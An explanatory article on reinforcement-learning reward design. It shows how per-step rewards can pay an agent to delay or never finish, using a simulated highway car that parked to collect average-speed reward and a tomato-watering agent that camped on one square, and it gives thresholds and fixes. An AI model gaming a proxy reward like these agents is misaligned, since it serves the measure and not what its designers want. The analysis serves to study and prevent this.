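# Rewards that give an agent no reason to leave or finish: how the error arises in traffic control and other sequential tasks, and how to correct it

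## What a reward tells an agent about when to stop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each step of a task, the program receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. A person decides beforehand how to compute the reward. In many tasks, that person also wants the program to reach an end point, such as the end of a road or the exit of a maze. The program learns to finish only if finishing leads to a larger total than carrying on, and it is easy to write a reward for which carrying on gives the larger total.

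Suppose a program drives a car in a traffic simulator, and at every half-second step it receives a reward equal to the average speed of all the vehicles on the road divided by the speed limit. The rewards stop when the car reaches the end of the road and leaves the simulation. Although this reward favors fast traffic, the car can collect more in total by blocking the road than by driving through. If traffic flows at half the limit and the car drives through in 100 steps, it collects 100 × 0.5 = 50. If it parks and slows the average to a tenth of the limit, it collects 0.1 per step, so it reaches 50 after 500 steps and keeps collecting. Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, trained simulated highway vehicles on a reward of this kind and got a policy under which a vehicle stopped on the road.

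### The terms, applied to the car

The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, here the driving program. The road, the other vehicles and the simulator's physics make up its environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, defines a *policy* as a mapping from each state of the environment to the probabilities of the possible actions. For the car, a state might consist of its own speed, the speeds of the vehicles ahead and behind, and the gaps between them, and an action is an acceleration. Training changes the policy but not the reward.

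An *episode* is one run of the task, which for the car means one trip. It ends when the agent reaches a *terminal state*, such as having left the road or having crashed. The *return* is the quantity that training tries to raise, and in its simplest form it is a plain sum over the episode:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Here T is the last step, which is not fixed in advance. The car's driving helps decide how many terms the sum has, and the parked car exploits this.

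Many methods weight the sum by a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a further 100 steps of delay cut a reward's weight to about 37 per cent. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite, so a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on what rewards can express, covers the case where designer and agent are separate parties. In that case the designer supplies the discounts along with the rewards, so the designer's choice, rather than the agent's own patience, determines how much the agent loses by exiting late.

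Last, a *time limit* is the number of steps after which the simulator cuts off the run, whatever the agent has done. Cui and colleagues used 2,000 steps of half a second each, or a little under 17 minutes.

### Why an ending is worth zero

The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. Nothing comes after a terminal state, so its value is always zero. Sutton and Barto represent the end of an episode as an *absorbing state*, which the agent never leaves and where every step gives a reward of zero. This lets one formula cover both tasks that end and tasks that do not.

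Once an episode ends, the agent's future reward is zero, and whether that is good or bad depends on what it would receive by staying. If the car can expect a positive sum of rewards from remaining on the road, it loses by leaving, but if the expected sum is negative, it gains by ending the episode in any way. Crashing and arriving are both followed by zero, so only the rewards received up to and including the last step can make one better than the other.

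*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a nearly minimal example of how rewards affect when an agent should stop. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state, which ends the episode. The task has two variants with the same states and moves but different rewards. When every reward is +1, the best policy is never to end the episode, and when every reward is −1, the best policy is to end it at once.

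Researchers ran into the same problem by accident in imitation learning, where an algorithm infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined methods in which a classifier judges how closely each action resembles the expert's, and a formula turns that judgement into a reward. One common formula never gives a negative reward. Agents trained on it could move in loops near the expert's path, collecting small positive rewards without attempting the task. In a toy example, the expert reaches the goal in two moves, but a path that doubles back and takes four has a higher return. Another common formula gives only negative rewards, which works against any task where the agent should stay alive. Neither formula was intended to influence when the agent stops. The bias came from the sign of the rewards and the value of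 zero that the algorithms implicitly assigned to the end of the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected it by having the algorithm learn a reward for the absorbing state as well.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) names the two pulls. Positive per-step rewards create *survival bias*, which draws the agent towards longer episodes. Negative per-step rewards create *early-termination bias*, or termination bias for short, which draws the agent towards ending the episode in any way it can.

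### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

A reward that favours long episodes is sometimes right for the task. Sutton and Barto describe a cart that must move so as to keep a hinged pole upright. A reward of +1 for every step until the pole falls suits this task, because the aim is to keep the pole up for as long as possible. In their second version, the task never ends, each fall brings −1, and every other step brings zero. This also favours keeping the pole up, because discounting makes later falls count less than early ones.

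Running a traffic light is a clearer case of a *continuing* task. In *Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings*, Laval and Zhou (2020) point out that signal control has no terminal state. An empty street network doesn't count as one, because it results from drivers no longer arriving, not from the controller's choices. Laval and Zhou therefore trained their controllers to raise the average reward per step over unlimited time, and measured each reward against that average. They found that earlier work on learned signal control had always divided the problem into episodes, which they call puzzling. They guess that this is because episodic training methods have a longer history and are built into most software.

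Two exercises in Sutton and Barto's book cover the effect of adding the same constant c to every reward, first in a continuing task and then in a maze. In the continuing task, this raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so only the differences between rewards matter. In the maze, it can change which policy is best. A robot that receives −1 per step until it escapes does best by escaping quickly, but if 2 is added to each reward, it receives +1 per step and does best by never getting out. The level of the rewards matters here because the value of having escaped stays at zero while the values of the other states change.

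The simulated highway is both kinds of task, because traffic keeps coming for as long as the simulation runs but each car's trip ends. A reward computed from the whole road, but given to a car only while it is on the road, measures a process that continues after the car leaves.

A time limit does not fully correct this. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two uses of a limit. In the first, the limit is part of the task, and the agent should do as well as it can in the time allowed. They argue that the agent's input should then include the time remaining, since the right action may depend on it. In one of their examples, a car is in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and receives a reward of 1 only on arrival. At each step, staying in the queue is safe and has a 50 per cent chance of moving the car up a place, while overtaking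 has an 80 per cent chance of moving it up a place and a 10 per cent chance of causing a collision. Staying is better when many steps remain, and overtaking is better when few do. In the second use, the limit is only a training convenience that lets the simulator restart often and shows the agent more varied situations.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used software library for building such tasks, makes the same distinction between *termination* and *truncation*. After termination the learning algorithm counts future reward as zero, while after truncation it adds an estimate of the reward the agent would have received later. The paper's example is a race of a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line is a termination, a car loses no reward for being about to crash just beyond it. If crossing the line is a truncation, training favours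 driving as though the race continued.

A time limit gives the parked car no reason to leave, whether it is treated as termination or as truncation. Termination caps the total reward the car can collect by staying parked. Truncation also counts the rewards the car would have collected after the cut-off, which makes parking look even better.

### What the designer wants, what gets measured, what gets rewarded

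In the highway example, the designer wants less congestion. Cui and colleagues judge a policy by *outflow*, the number of vehicles leaving the road per hour, but during training they reward each car with the average speed. People often confuse the goal, the evaluation measure and the reward, which makes the parked car hard to understand. It may be doing well by the reward even though it is doing terribly by outflow.

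Papers describe the gap between an agent's reward and what its designer wants in different ways. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes r* for a reward function that represents the designer's preferences and r̂ for the *proxy* that the agent optimises instead, on the ground that the preferences are too complex to specify exactly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, scores agents with a *performance function* that they never observe and that may or may not match their reward. Such a measure is still a person's attempt to write down what they want. For driving, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among the people whose interests such a measure should reflect, and report that they found no research on how to measure how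 well it does so.

A designer can sometimes use the measure itself as the reward. Cui and colleagues saw an obstacle to this in the version of the highway task where each car learns from its own rewards, because a car's driving affects outflow only after that car has left and can no longer receive a reward. Unlike a measure, a reward has to reach the agent in time for the agent to learn from it. This is a good reason for the two to differ, but the designer should record the difference. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a proposed template for documenting such systems, has one entry for the goal and another for the performance metrics inside the reward. In the second entry, designers should also report any metrics they use for tuning but leave out of the reward.

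### Three faults that look alike

A car standing still on a simulated road may be there for any of three reasons, and they call for different repairs.

**The reward does not depend on how long the agent takes.** Sutton and Barto give the textbook case as an exercise. A designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, with no discounting, and finds that it shows no improvement at escaping. The return is 1 whether the robot escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so it has a reason to get out eventually but no reason to do so quickly. Knox and colleagues warn more generally that a reward is unaffected by any outcome it leaves out. Time is an easy outcome to leave out. A discount factor below 1 fixes this particular problem by making earlier escapes worth more. At γ = 0.99, escaping on the tenth step is worth about 0.91 and escaping on the hundredth about 0.37.

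**The reward encourages delay.** The agent can collect positive reward while it puts off the end, so training actively pushes it towards staying. The car on the average-speed reward is one example. Another is an agent in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) whose task was to water tomatoes on a small grid. The true reward counted each tomato once, on the first visit. The agent instead trained on a reward learned from comparisons between pairs of runs, which always favored the run that visited more tomato squares. The learned reward was positive on every entry to a tomato square, and the agent stayed on one square and never visited the rest. Discounting doesn't fix this, because it shrinks the later rewards for staying without making any of them negative.

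**The reward is sound, but training settles on a poor policy.** Knox and colleagues discuss a car with a heavy penalty for collisions. Good driving would earn a higher return than staying parked, but a beginner crashes so often that parking beats any driving it can yet manage. Training may then get stuck in a "conservative local optimum of not moving", where every small change to the policy makes it worse, although a very different policy would be much better. They suggest keeping the true penalty and changing the training, either by starting from a more competent policy or by gradually raising the weight on collisions as the driving improves. Pardo and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated robot that received a small bonus for each step it stayed alive. Trained without discounting and without information about how much time remained, it learned to stay in place and collect at least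 the bonus.

At least in simple cases, the designer can tell which of these has happened by comparing returns, but not by watching the car. The designer computes the returns of the stopped car and of a car that drives as intended, using the same discount factor and time limit. If the stopped car's return is higher, the reward favours delay. Equal returns suggest that the reward is indifferent between the two, and a lower return for the stopped car suggests a problem with the training. Published work often omits the returns needed for this comparison. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight papers on autonomous driving whose rewards included hints about how to drive, and only three reported the return. The others used different measures to evaluate their policies, which made it hard to know whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from imperfect optimisation of it.

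The faults can also occur together. Cui and colleagues give two reasons why their vehicle stopped. The reward does not encourage a car to leave, and early in training a car that stays longer collects more reward, and the policy can then become trapped at a local optimum.

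## Working out whether a reward pays for staying

A designer can do much of this comparison on paper before training anything. In the simplest case, the agent receives a constant reward r for every step it stays and a bonus B for finishing, which it can do at any time. The comparison then depends on r, B and the discount factor γ.

### Finishing now or staying for ever

An agent that finishes at once receives B and then nothing. An agent that stays for ever receives

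S = r + γr + γ²r + γ³r + …

After the first term, the rest of the series is the whole series again, multiplied by γ. So S = r + γS, and solving for S gives r/(1 − γ). Finishing now beats staying for ever only if

B > r/(1 − γ)

Take r = 0.5, which is what the highway car receives when traffic flows at half the limit. The bonus must then exceed 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999. (If the finishing step pays r as well as the bonus, the threshold falls by r, to 49.5 and 499.5.)

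Without discounting, the rewards for staying for ever add up to infinity, and no bonus can match them. A time limit makes the sum finite. With h steps left, an agent that stays until the cut-off collects r·h, and finishing now beats that only if

B > r·h

Over the 2,000 steps that Cui and colleagues allowed, a reward of 0.5 per step adds up to 1,000.

Under both thresholds, the bonus has to exceed the reward per step times the number of steps the agent can expect to continue. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, interprets a discount factor of γ as a 1 − γ chance that the task ends at the next step, so γ = 0.99 means expecting about 100 more steps. At half a second per step, that is about 50 seconds of traffic, while γ = 0.999 gives a little over eight minutes.

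The agent can also stay for a while and then finish. Delaying by one step earns an extra r but reduces the bonus from B to γB, so it raises the return whenever r > (1 − γ)B, which is the first inequality reversed. The agent faces the same choice at every later step, so with discounting, every delay lowers the return if B is above r/(1 − γ) and raises it if B is below.

Without discounting, a bonus for finishing is worth the same however late the agent collects it. If the per-step reward r is positive, the agent therefore gains by delaying, no matter how large the bonus is. The condition B > r·h only makes leaving now better than never leaving. For example, a bonus of 1,200 exceeds the threshold of 1,000, but an agent that waits 1,999 steps and finishes on the last one collects 999.5 + 1,200 = 2,199.5.

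Combining discounting with a time limit leaves a smaller version of this gap. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 0.5 per step for 2,000 steps has a discounted total of about 432, so a bonus of 450 is better than never finishing. But the agent still gains by delaying the bonus, because 450 is less than r/(1 − γ), which is 500. A designer who wants the agent to finish promptly should compare the bonus with r/(1 − γ) and ignore the time limit.

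In *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-based Planning Agents*, An, Ding and Du (2024) derived a condition that also covers rewards that differ between states. Their agents use a model of the environment to predict where each sequence of actions leads, and choose the sequence with the highest total reward. They note that designers usually set the goal's reward to an arbitrary large number such as 9999, which fails if another state has a similar reward. Under their condition, the goal's reward, discounted to the latest step at which the agent should arrive, must exceed the total discounted reward along every path that avoids the goal. They assume that rewards are never negative, the environment is deterministic and the model is accurate.

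The bound compares plans that reach the goal with plans that don't, so it doesn't ensure that arriving early scores higher than arriving late. This matters because these agents carry out only the first action of each plan before planning again. Suppose r = 0.5, γ = 0.99, the bonus is 10, and an agent next to the exit plans 10 steps ahead. Staying for 10 steps earns about 4.8, and the bonus is still worth about 9.0 after 10 steps, so the condition holds. But finishing at once earns 10, while waiting nine steps and finishing on the tenth earns about 13.5. The agent therefore waits one step, plans again, reaches the same conclusion and never leaves, a problem that checking the bonus against the threshold of 50 would have revealed.

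### How much discounting hurries an agent

The robot in Sutton and Barto's maze exercise receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, so B = 1 and r = 0. The bonus exceeds the threshold, but without discounting (γ = 1), delaying escape by one step reduces the return by (1 − γ)B = 0, so the robot has no reason to hurry.

A robot in this position may also have trouble learning to escape. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, recount a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons about Q-learning, a method that estimates the return from each action in each state. If every estimate starts at zero and the robot is rewarded only for reaching the exit, it explores at random until it happens to get there. The time it needs to learn good behaviour can grow exponentially with the number of states. Discounting doesn't help before the robot first finds the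 exit, because all its rewards until then are zero.

Once the robot has found the exit, discounting does make an earlier escape worth more, but only slightly when γ is near 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0.999 the same two wasted steps would cost about 0.002. Raising γ weakens the pressure to hurry and raises the bonus needed to outweigh a reward for staying:

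| Discount factor | Bonus needed if staying pays 0.5 per step | Share of the bonus lost by finishing 10 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 65% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 9.6% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1.0% |
| No discounting, 2,000 steps left | 1,000, and only to beat never finishing | 0% |

A designer can easily cancel such a weak pressure by accident. At γ = 0.99, waiting one step at the exit lowers the maze robot's return by 0.01. If the designer later adds a reward of 0.02 per step for keeping clear of the walls, the robot does better by standing in open space forever, for a return of 2, than by escaping, for a return of 1.

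Lowering γ gives the agent a stronger reason to finish soon, but it also makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, an exit reward 100 steps away is worth only about 0.00003 of its full value at the start, so it provides very little training signal. Murphy warns that an agent with too small a discount factor becomes greedy, and at γ = 0 it counts only the next reward.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about who chooses γ. Sowerby and colleagues treat it as part of the environment, which the person designing the reward has to accept. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which studies tasks that never end, treats it as a setting of the learning algorithm. That view is reasonable for those tasks. In a task that ends, however, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to make training more far-sighted also multiplies the required bonus by ten, so anyone who changes γ should redo the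 calculation.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Designers often shift rewards up or down, for instance to keep them all positive or to centre them on zero. This is harmless if the agent can't affect how many rewards it receives, but may not be if it can.

In a task that never ends, the agent can't change how long it collects rewards, so adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every state by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Naik and colleagues give an example with a cycle of three states, A, B and C. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 3, and the other two moves give 0. At γ = 0.99, the values of A, B and C are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Adding 1 to every reward would raise each value by 100 without changing the differences between them.

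In a task that ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c·T to the undiscounted return of a T-step episode, so a positive c favors longer episodes. If an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a 10-step or a 40-step route, with no other rewards, both routes return 1. Adding 0.1 to every reward gives 2 for the short route and 5 for the long one, which makes the agent prefer the long route. Subtracting 0.1 instead gives 0 and −3, which makes it prefer the short route, or possibly a quick crash if one is available. Even a constant of 0.001 would decide between the routes, because their returns are otherwise equal.

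Discounting gives the short route an initial advantage. At γ = 0.99, the short route returns about 0.91 and the long route about 0.68 before any shift. Adding 0.1 still reverses the order, giving about 1.87 and 3.99, but adding a constant below about 0.01 does not. This limit is the same stay-or-finish threshold as before, for a bonus of 1.

The reversal can happen only if the agent influences the length of the episode. In *Machine Learning Worksheet 6*, Schmidhuber, Graves and colleagues asked students at the Technical University of Munich to prove that a constant added to every reward changes nothing in an episodic task, which seems to contradict the reversal. Their episode has a given length τ. If every policy lasts exactly τ steps, every policy gains the same amount and the claim holds. It fails if reaching the goal early ends the episode early.

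A designer could also remove the effect by continuing to add the constant after the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues write the return of a final state as its own reward plus γrₐ/(1 − γ), where rₐ is the reward for each step in the absorbing state. If rₐ rises by the same c as every other reward, the final state gains c/(1 − γ) like every other state, and finishing is no worse than before. In their imitation-learning experiments, using this formula directly was much less stable than having the algorithm compute the value step by step.

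Adding a constant to every reward can also affect how fast an agent learns, which gives designers a reason to do it. Naik and colleagues tested Q-learning on a task where an agent admits or rejects jobs arriving at a set of servers. They compared five versions, with −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 added to every reward. The best policy is the same in all five, but ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across them. The algorithm has to learn the large offset shared by all the action values as well as the small differences between them, and errors in the offset can hide those differences. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward, which they call *reward centering*, made performance nearly the same across all five versions. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that centering improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested.

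Centering a reward, which means subtracting its average, is unsafe in a task that ends. Naik and colleagues describe a grid world that gives a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal. Centering turns every reward into zero, so all policies become equally good and the agent has no reason to hurry. Traffic is both a continuing task and one that ends, because the flow continues while each vehicle's trip ends. *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) applies the continuing-task argument to groups of vehicles. Before centering a reward, a designer should check whether a vehicle stops receiving rewards when it leaves the road.

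### What the calculation leaves out

A real reward usually varies with what the agent does, and a designer who compares only whole trips can miss an incentive to stay. The car from the first example receives 0.5 per step while it drives and 0.1 while it blocks the road. At γ = 0.99, driving through in 100 steps returns about 31.7, and parking at the start forever returns 10. One step before the end of the road, however, leaving earns a last 0.5 and parking still earns 10. If parking there slows traffic as much as parking anywhere else, the car does better to drive for 99 steps and stop just short of the exit, for a return of about 35.2. The comparison therefore has to include the states from which the agent can finish immediately. At γ = 0.999, comparing whole trips is enough to reveal the problem, since driving through returns about 48 and parking at the start returns 100.

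*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general test for rewards that vary. It defines a loop as a sequence of moves that starts and ends in the same state. In an undiscounted task without chance, the designer looks for the loop with the highest total reward. If that total is positive, the agent can collect an unlimited return by repeating the loop for ever, so the best policy never ends the task. If it is negative, looping for ever lowers the return without limit, so the best policy finishes. A single loop with a positive total is enough to keep the agent from finishing, even if every other loop has a negative total. If the task involves chance, the designer instead needs to find the highest average reward per step that any policy can sustain.

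They were mainly concerned with rewards that an algorithm learns from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. When the two clips have equal length, adding a constant to every reward raises both totals equally, so the right constant can't be inferred from the choices. In a task that can end, this arbitrary constant may determine whether ending is desirable. The researchers compared two uses of the learned function in small grid worlds. One agent took whichever action had the highest immediate score, so adding a constant couldn't change its choice. The other treated the scores as rewards and added them up. The two agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those results matched a prediction based on whether the best loop had a positive or negative total reward. Adding clips that continued past the end of the task, with zero reward there, reduced the bias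 but did not eliminate it. The researchers suggest that this problem may partly explain why every episode is so often forced to the same length.

A task may also have several endings, and then a single B is not enough. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* makes this objection to learning one reward for the absorbing state, since only some endings may count as completing the task. The designer needs a separate comparison for each ending, including crashes. An and colleagues give a rule for ranking goals in which the reward for each goal must be more than J times the reward for the next best goal, where J is the number of steps allowed. With 100 steps and three goals, the rewards would have to be something like 1, 101 and 10,102. The gaps are this large because the rule allows for an agent that collects the lesser reward at every step. Smaller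 gaps can be enough if each goal ends the episode and gives its reward only once.

Other learning agents make r uncertain. A parked car receives 0.1 per step only because other vehicles are still moving. If they all park, the average speed and the reward for staying both fall to zero, so any positive bonus is large enough. But a car stuck behind a parked one can't collect the bonus, however large it is. The designer can repeat the calculation for a few cases, such as one car parking while the rest drive properly, or half the cars parking. The answer for one case may not hold later in training, when the other cars have changed their behaviour.

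Finally, the thresholds concern the best policy, which training may not find. Sowerby and colleagues generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid world with a goal and a patch of lava. About 5,000 of them made the intended policy the best one, and Q-learning found that policy much faster with some of these than with others. One reason is the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. For a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, the researchers calculated a gap of about 0.0024 when only the goal gave a reward and about 0.0485 when each step gave a reward of −1. Heading for the goal is the best policy under both rewards, but the agent learned it faster under the second.

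A bonus that barely exceeds the threshold also leaves only a small gap between the returns from exiting and waiting. With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a bonus of 51 passes the test, but an agent at the exit loses only 0.01 of a return of about 50 by waiting a step. A small error in its estimates could hide that loss, so the designer should leave a wider margin.

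## Vehicles that gained by staying on the road

Cui and colleagues trained simulated cars with a reward for average speed, a step penalty and an exit bonus, alone and in combination, and measured how much traffic got through under each reward. Their results are the most direct evidence on the parked car, although some fit the stay-or-finish calculation badly.

### The road and the cars

The simulated highway is a single lane 700 metres long. A 200-metre ramp joins it after 600 metres, and vehicles leave the simulation at the end of the highway. The target inflow is 2,000 vehicles an hour on the highway and 200 on the ramp. One in ten of the highway vehicles is an automated vehicle (AV) driven by the learned policy. All the others follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can while staying at least a second behind the vehicle in front.

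Vehicles that merge make others brake, and the braking spreads backwards as stop-and-go waves. An AV can prevent some of this by slowing down early and leaving a gap, so the vehicles behind it slow gently. A good policy therefore has to drive slowly at times, which makes it harder to write a reward that rules out stopping.

All AVs share one policy, but each acts on its own observations: its speed, the speeds and gaps of the vehicles directly ahead and behind, the distance to the merge, the average speed over that distance, and the speed and position of the next vehicle on the ramp. Training pools the experience of all AVs, but each AV receives its own rewards, and only while it is on the road. The simulator enforces safe driving, so an AV cannot end its episode early by crashing. The episode ends only when the AV drives off the end of the road or the time limit is reached.

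### Why a reward for speed does not hurry a car

Suppose first that an AV's reward at each step is its own speed divided by the maximum speed. This looks like a reason to drive fast. But a faster car also leaves sooner and collects fewer rewards, and on a road of fixed length the two effects cancel. Let v₁, v₂, … v_T be the car's speeds, Δt the length of a step and L the length of the road. The distances covered in the separate steps add up to the whole road:

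v₁Δt + v₂Δt + … + v_TΔt = L

Dividing both sides by Δt and by the maximum speed, V_max, gives the undiscounted return:

G = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T)/V_max = L/(V_max Δt)

The car's speed has dropped out, so every trip that reaches the end has the same return.

Cui and colleagues don't give the maximum speed. Vinitsky's dissertation on automated vehicles in traffic, *From sim-to-real* (2022), mentions a limit of 30 metres per second for another road in the benchmark set on which Cui and colleagues based their merge. The calculations here assume the same limit. The return is then 700/(30 × 0.5), or about 46.7, whether a car gets 0.67 on each of 70 steps at 20 metres per second or 0.33 on each of 140 steps at 10 metres per second.

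Discounting adds a slight reason to hurry. The appendix to the full version of the paper lists a discount factor of 0.998 for these cars. This gives the faster trip a return of 43.6 and the slower one 40.7, so a car that takes twice as long reduces its return by about 7 per cent.

The reward in the experiment was the average speed of all vehicles on the road, which even a parked car collects. Write V̄ for that average and v for the car's own average speed over its trip. The trip lasts L/(vΔt) steps and each step pays V̄/V_max, so

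G = L/(V_max Δt) × V̄/v

A car that keeps pace with the traffic gets 46.7, as before, but one driving at half the average speed gets 93.3 if the other cars maintain their speed.

On a single lane, a stopped car holds up everything behind it, so the other vehicles can't all keep up their speed. But traffic from a ramp joins ahead of a car that stops before the merge. Cui and colleagues saw an AV running the trained policy stop and let the merging vehicles go by at full speed, which earned it more speed-based reward.

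Average traffic speed fell to 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace. Outflow was 271 vehicles an hour, compared with 1,558 when simulated humans drove every vehicle. About 567 vehicles an hour entered the road, so over a run of 1,000 seconds about 80 more vehicles entered than left.

Even in this jam, a car could gain by staying on the road. At an average speed of 1.54 metres per second, it would receive a reward of about 0.051 per step, or 103 over 2,000 steps, which is more than twice the undiscounted return from driving through.

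At the discount factor used in training, staying in the jam for the whole run is worth about 25, while driving through at 16 metres per second, in traffic moving at the same speed, is worth about 43. By their own reward, the cars were worse off in the jam than they would have been in flowing traffic, which fits the researchers' view that training had become trapped at a local optimum. But the car at the front of the queue had little reason to release it, because most of the benefit would have gone to the cars behind. With 100 metres left to drive, the front car could collect only about 7 more by leaving, even in flowing traffic.

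### What the penalty and the bonus changed

The corrected reward has two parts. At each step on the road, an AV receives

r = −η₁ + η₂ × (average speed of all vehicles)/V_max

and on the step when it leaves, it receives the bonus instead. The weights η₁ and η₂ are never negative and add up to 1, so a larger penalty means a smaller share for average speed. Cui and colleagues trained policies with nine settings:

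| Penalty weight η₁ | Average-speed weight η₂ | Exit bonus | Outflow (vehicles/hour) | Inflow (vehicles/hour) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | – | – | 1,558 | 1,725 | 7.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 271 | 567 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1,745 | 1,808 | 13.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,750 | 1,808 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 1,772 | 1,832 | 15.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1,622 | 1,685 | 14.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 1,791 | 1,851 | 15.9 |
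| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 1,797 | 1,857 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 20 | 1,741 | 1,802 | 15.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 1,750 | 1,810 | 15.6 |

Either correction alone raised outflow from 271 to about 1,750 vehicles an hour, 12 per cent more than human drivers achieved. Using both added another 22, and giving average speed a 20 per cent share of the reward added 25 more. The best result is close to the 1,804 reached by a single central controller rewarded for outflow. Such a controller stays in the simulation for the whole run, so it can receive a reward for cars that have left.

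Putting some average speed back into the reward may seem odd after the trouble it caused. A car that pays only for its own delay has no reason to make room for others, and in preliminary experiments Cui and colleagues found that such cars did worse than cars with a mixed reward. In the final table the gain is small, at most 1.4 per cent over penalty and bonus alone, and it disappears when the share rises to 30 or 50 per cent. (Their text credits the best outflow to the 10 per cent share, but both of their tables that cover this setting give it 1,791.)

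Differences of this size may come from chance variation in training. For each setting, Cui and colleagues trained three policies, kept the one with the highest return and tested it in 100 simulations. The confidence intervals on outflow extend at most 8 vehicles an hour either way, but they only reflect how that policy's results vary with different arrivals of traffic, not how much the result would change if training were repeated. The researchers also report that performance varied widely during training and that the policies did not always reach the figures in the table.

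If the reward is sound, keeping the run with the highest return tends to select the policy that moves traffic best, but if the reward is faulty, it may select the policy that exploits the fault most. The two discarded runs on average speed alone could therefore have had a higher outflow than 271. The gap between 271 and 1,750 is still hard to attribute to chance. The gap between 1,750 and 1,797 is much less certain, especially since changes to the cars' inputs had larger effects. With a 10 per cent share and the bonus, removing the information about the merge and the traffic ahead cut outflow from 1,791 to 1,611.

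### The setting that fits badly

With a penalty weight of 0.9, an average-speed weight of 0.1 and no bonus, outflow was only 1,622 vehicles an hour, 128 lower than with the pure penalty. This happened even though the formula gives each car a net penalty of between 0.8 and 0.9 per step on the road, which should give it nearly as much incentive to leave quickly as a penalty of 1 per step.

Adding the bonus then raised outflow by 169, which is just as puzzling. A car that is going to leave anyway receives the bonus of 20 eventually. At a discount factor of 0.998, each step of delay reduces the bonus's value by only 0.04, about a twentieth of what the penalty already subtracts per step. With the pure penalty, the same bonus raised outflow by only 22.

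The low figure could be the result of three unlucky training runs, or the cars may have trained on a reward with a different scale from the printed one. For the setting with the 10 per cent share and the bonus, Cui and colleagues report returns of between 426 and 477 per episode. The printed formula can't produce positive returns in that setting, because even at 30 metres per second a car needs about 47 steps to cover the road and loses at least 0.8 on each, or 37 in all, which is more than the bonus of 20.

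Elsewhere, the researchers give −0.1 per step as an example of the penalty. If the penalty were on that scale and average speed kept its full scale, a car in the odd setting would lose only about 0.04 per step, compared with 0.1 under the pure penalty, and the bonus would roughly double what it loses through delay. That would explain the low outflow without the bonus and the recovery with it. But the same assumption implies returns nearer 700 than 477, so it can't be quite right either. Checking the reward in the researchers' published code, then repeating this setting with more training runs, would probably settle the question.

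### Why a bonus of 20 was enough

As printed, the reward for staying is negative at any speed below the maximum whenever the penalty weight is 0.5 or more. The weight is that high in seven of the nine settings, so they need no bonus to pass the stay-or-finish test. The bonus has to outweigh a positive reward for staying only where the penalty is zero.

In that setting, the bonus must exceed r/(1 − γ) to pass the test, which at γ = 0.998 is 500 times the reward per step. The table below applies the test at four traffic speeds, again assuming a maximum of 30 metres per second. The free-flowing speed comes from *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (Zhang, Macke and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by mostly the same group, which fitted the speed to simulated traffic on the same kind of merge.

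| Traffic | Average speed (m/s) | Reward for staying, per step | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing | 21 | 0.70 | 350 |
| Under the bonus-only policy | 13.1 | 0.44 | 218 |
| Human drivers only | 7.3 | 0.24 | 121 |
| Jam under average speed alone | 1.5 | 0.05 | 26 |

A bonus of 20 is too small in every row. It would be enough only if traffic moved at less than 1.2 metres per second. The assumed maximum speed hardly affects this conclusion, because at 13.1 metres per second a bonus of 20 would be enough only if the maximum were above 300.

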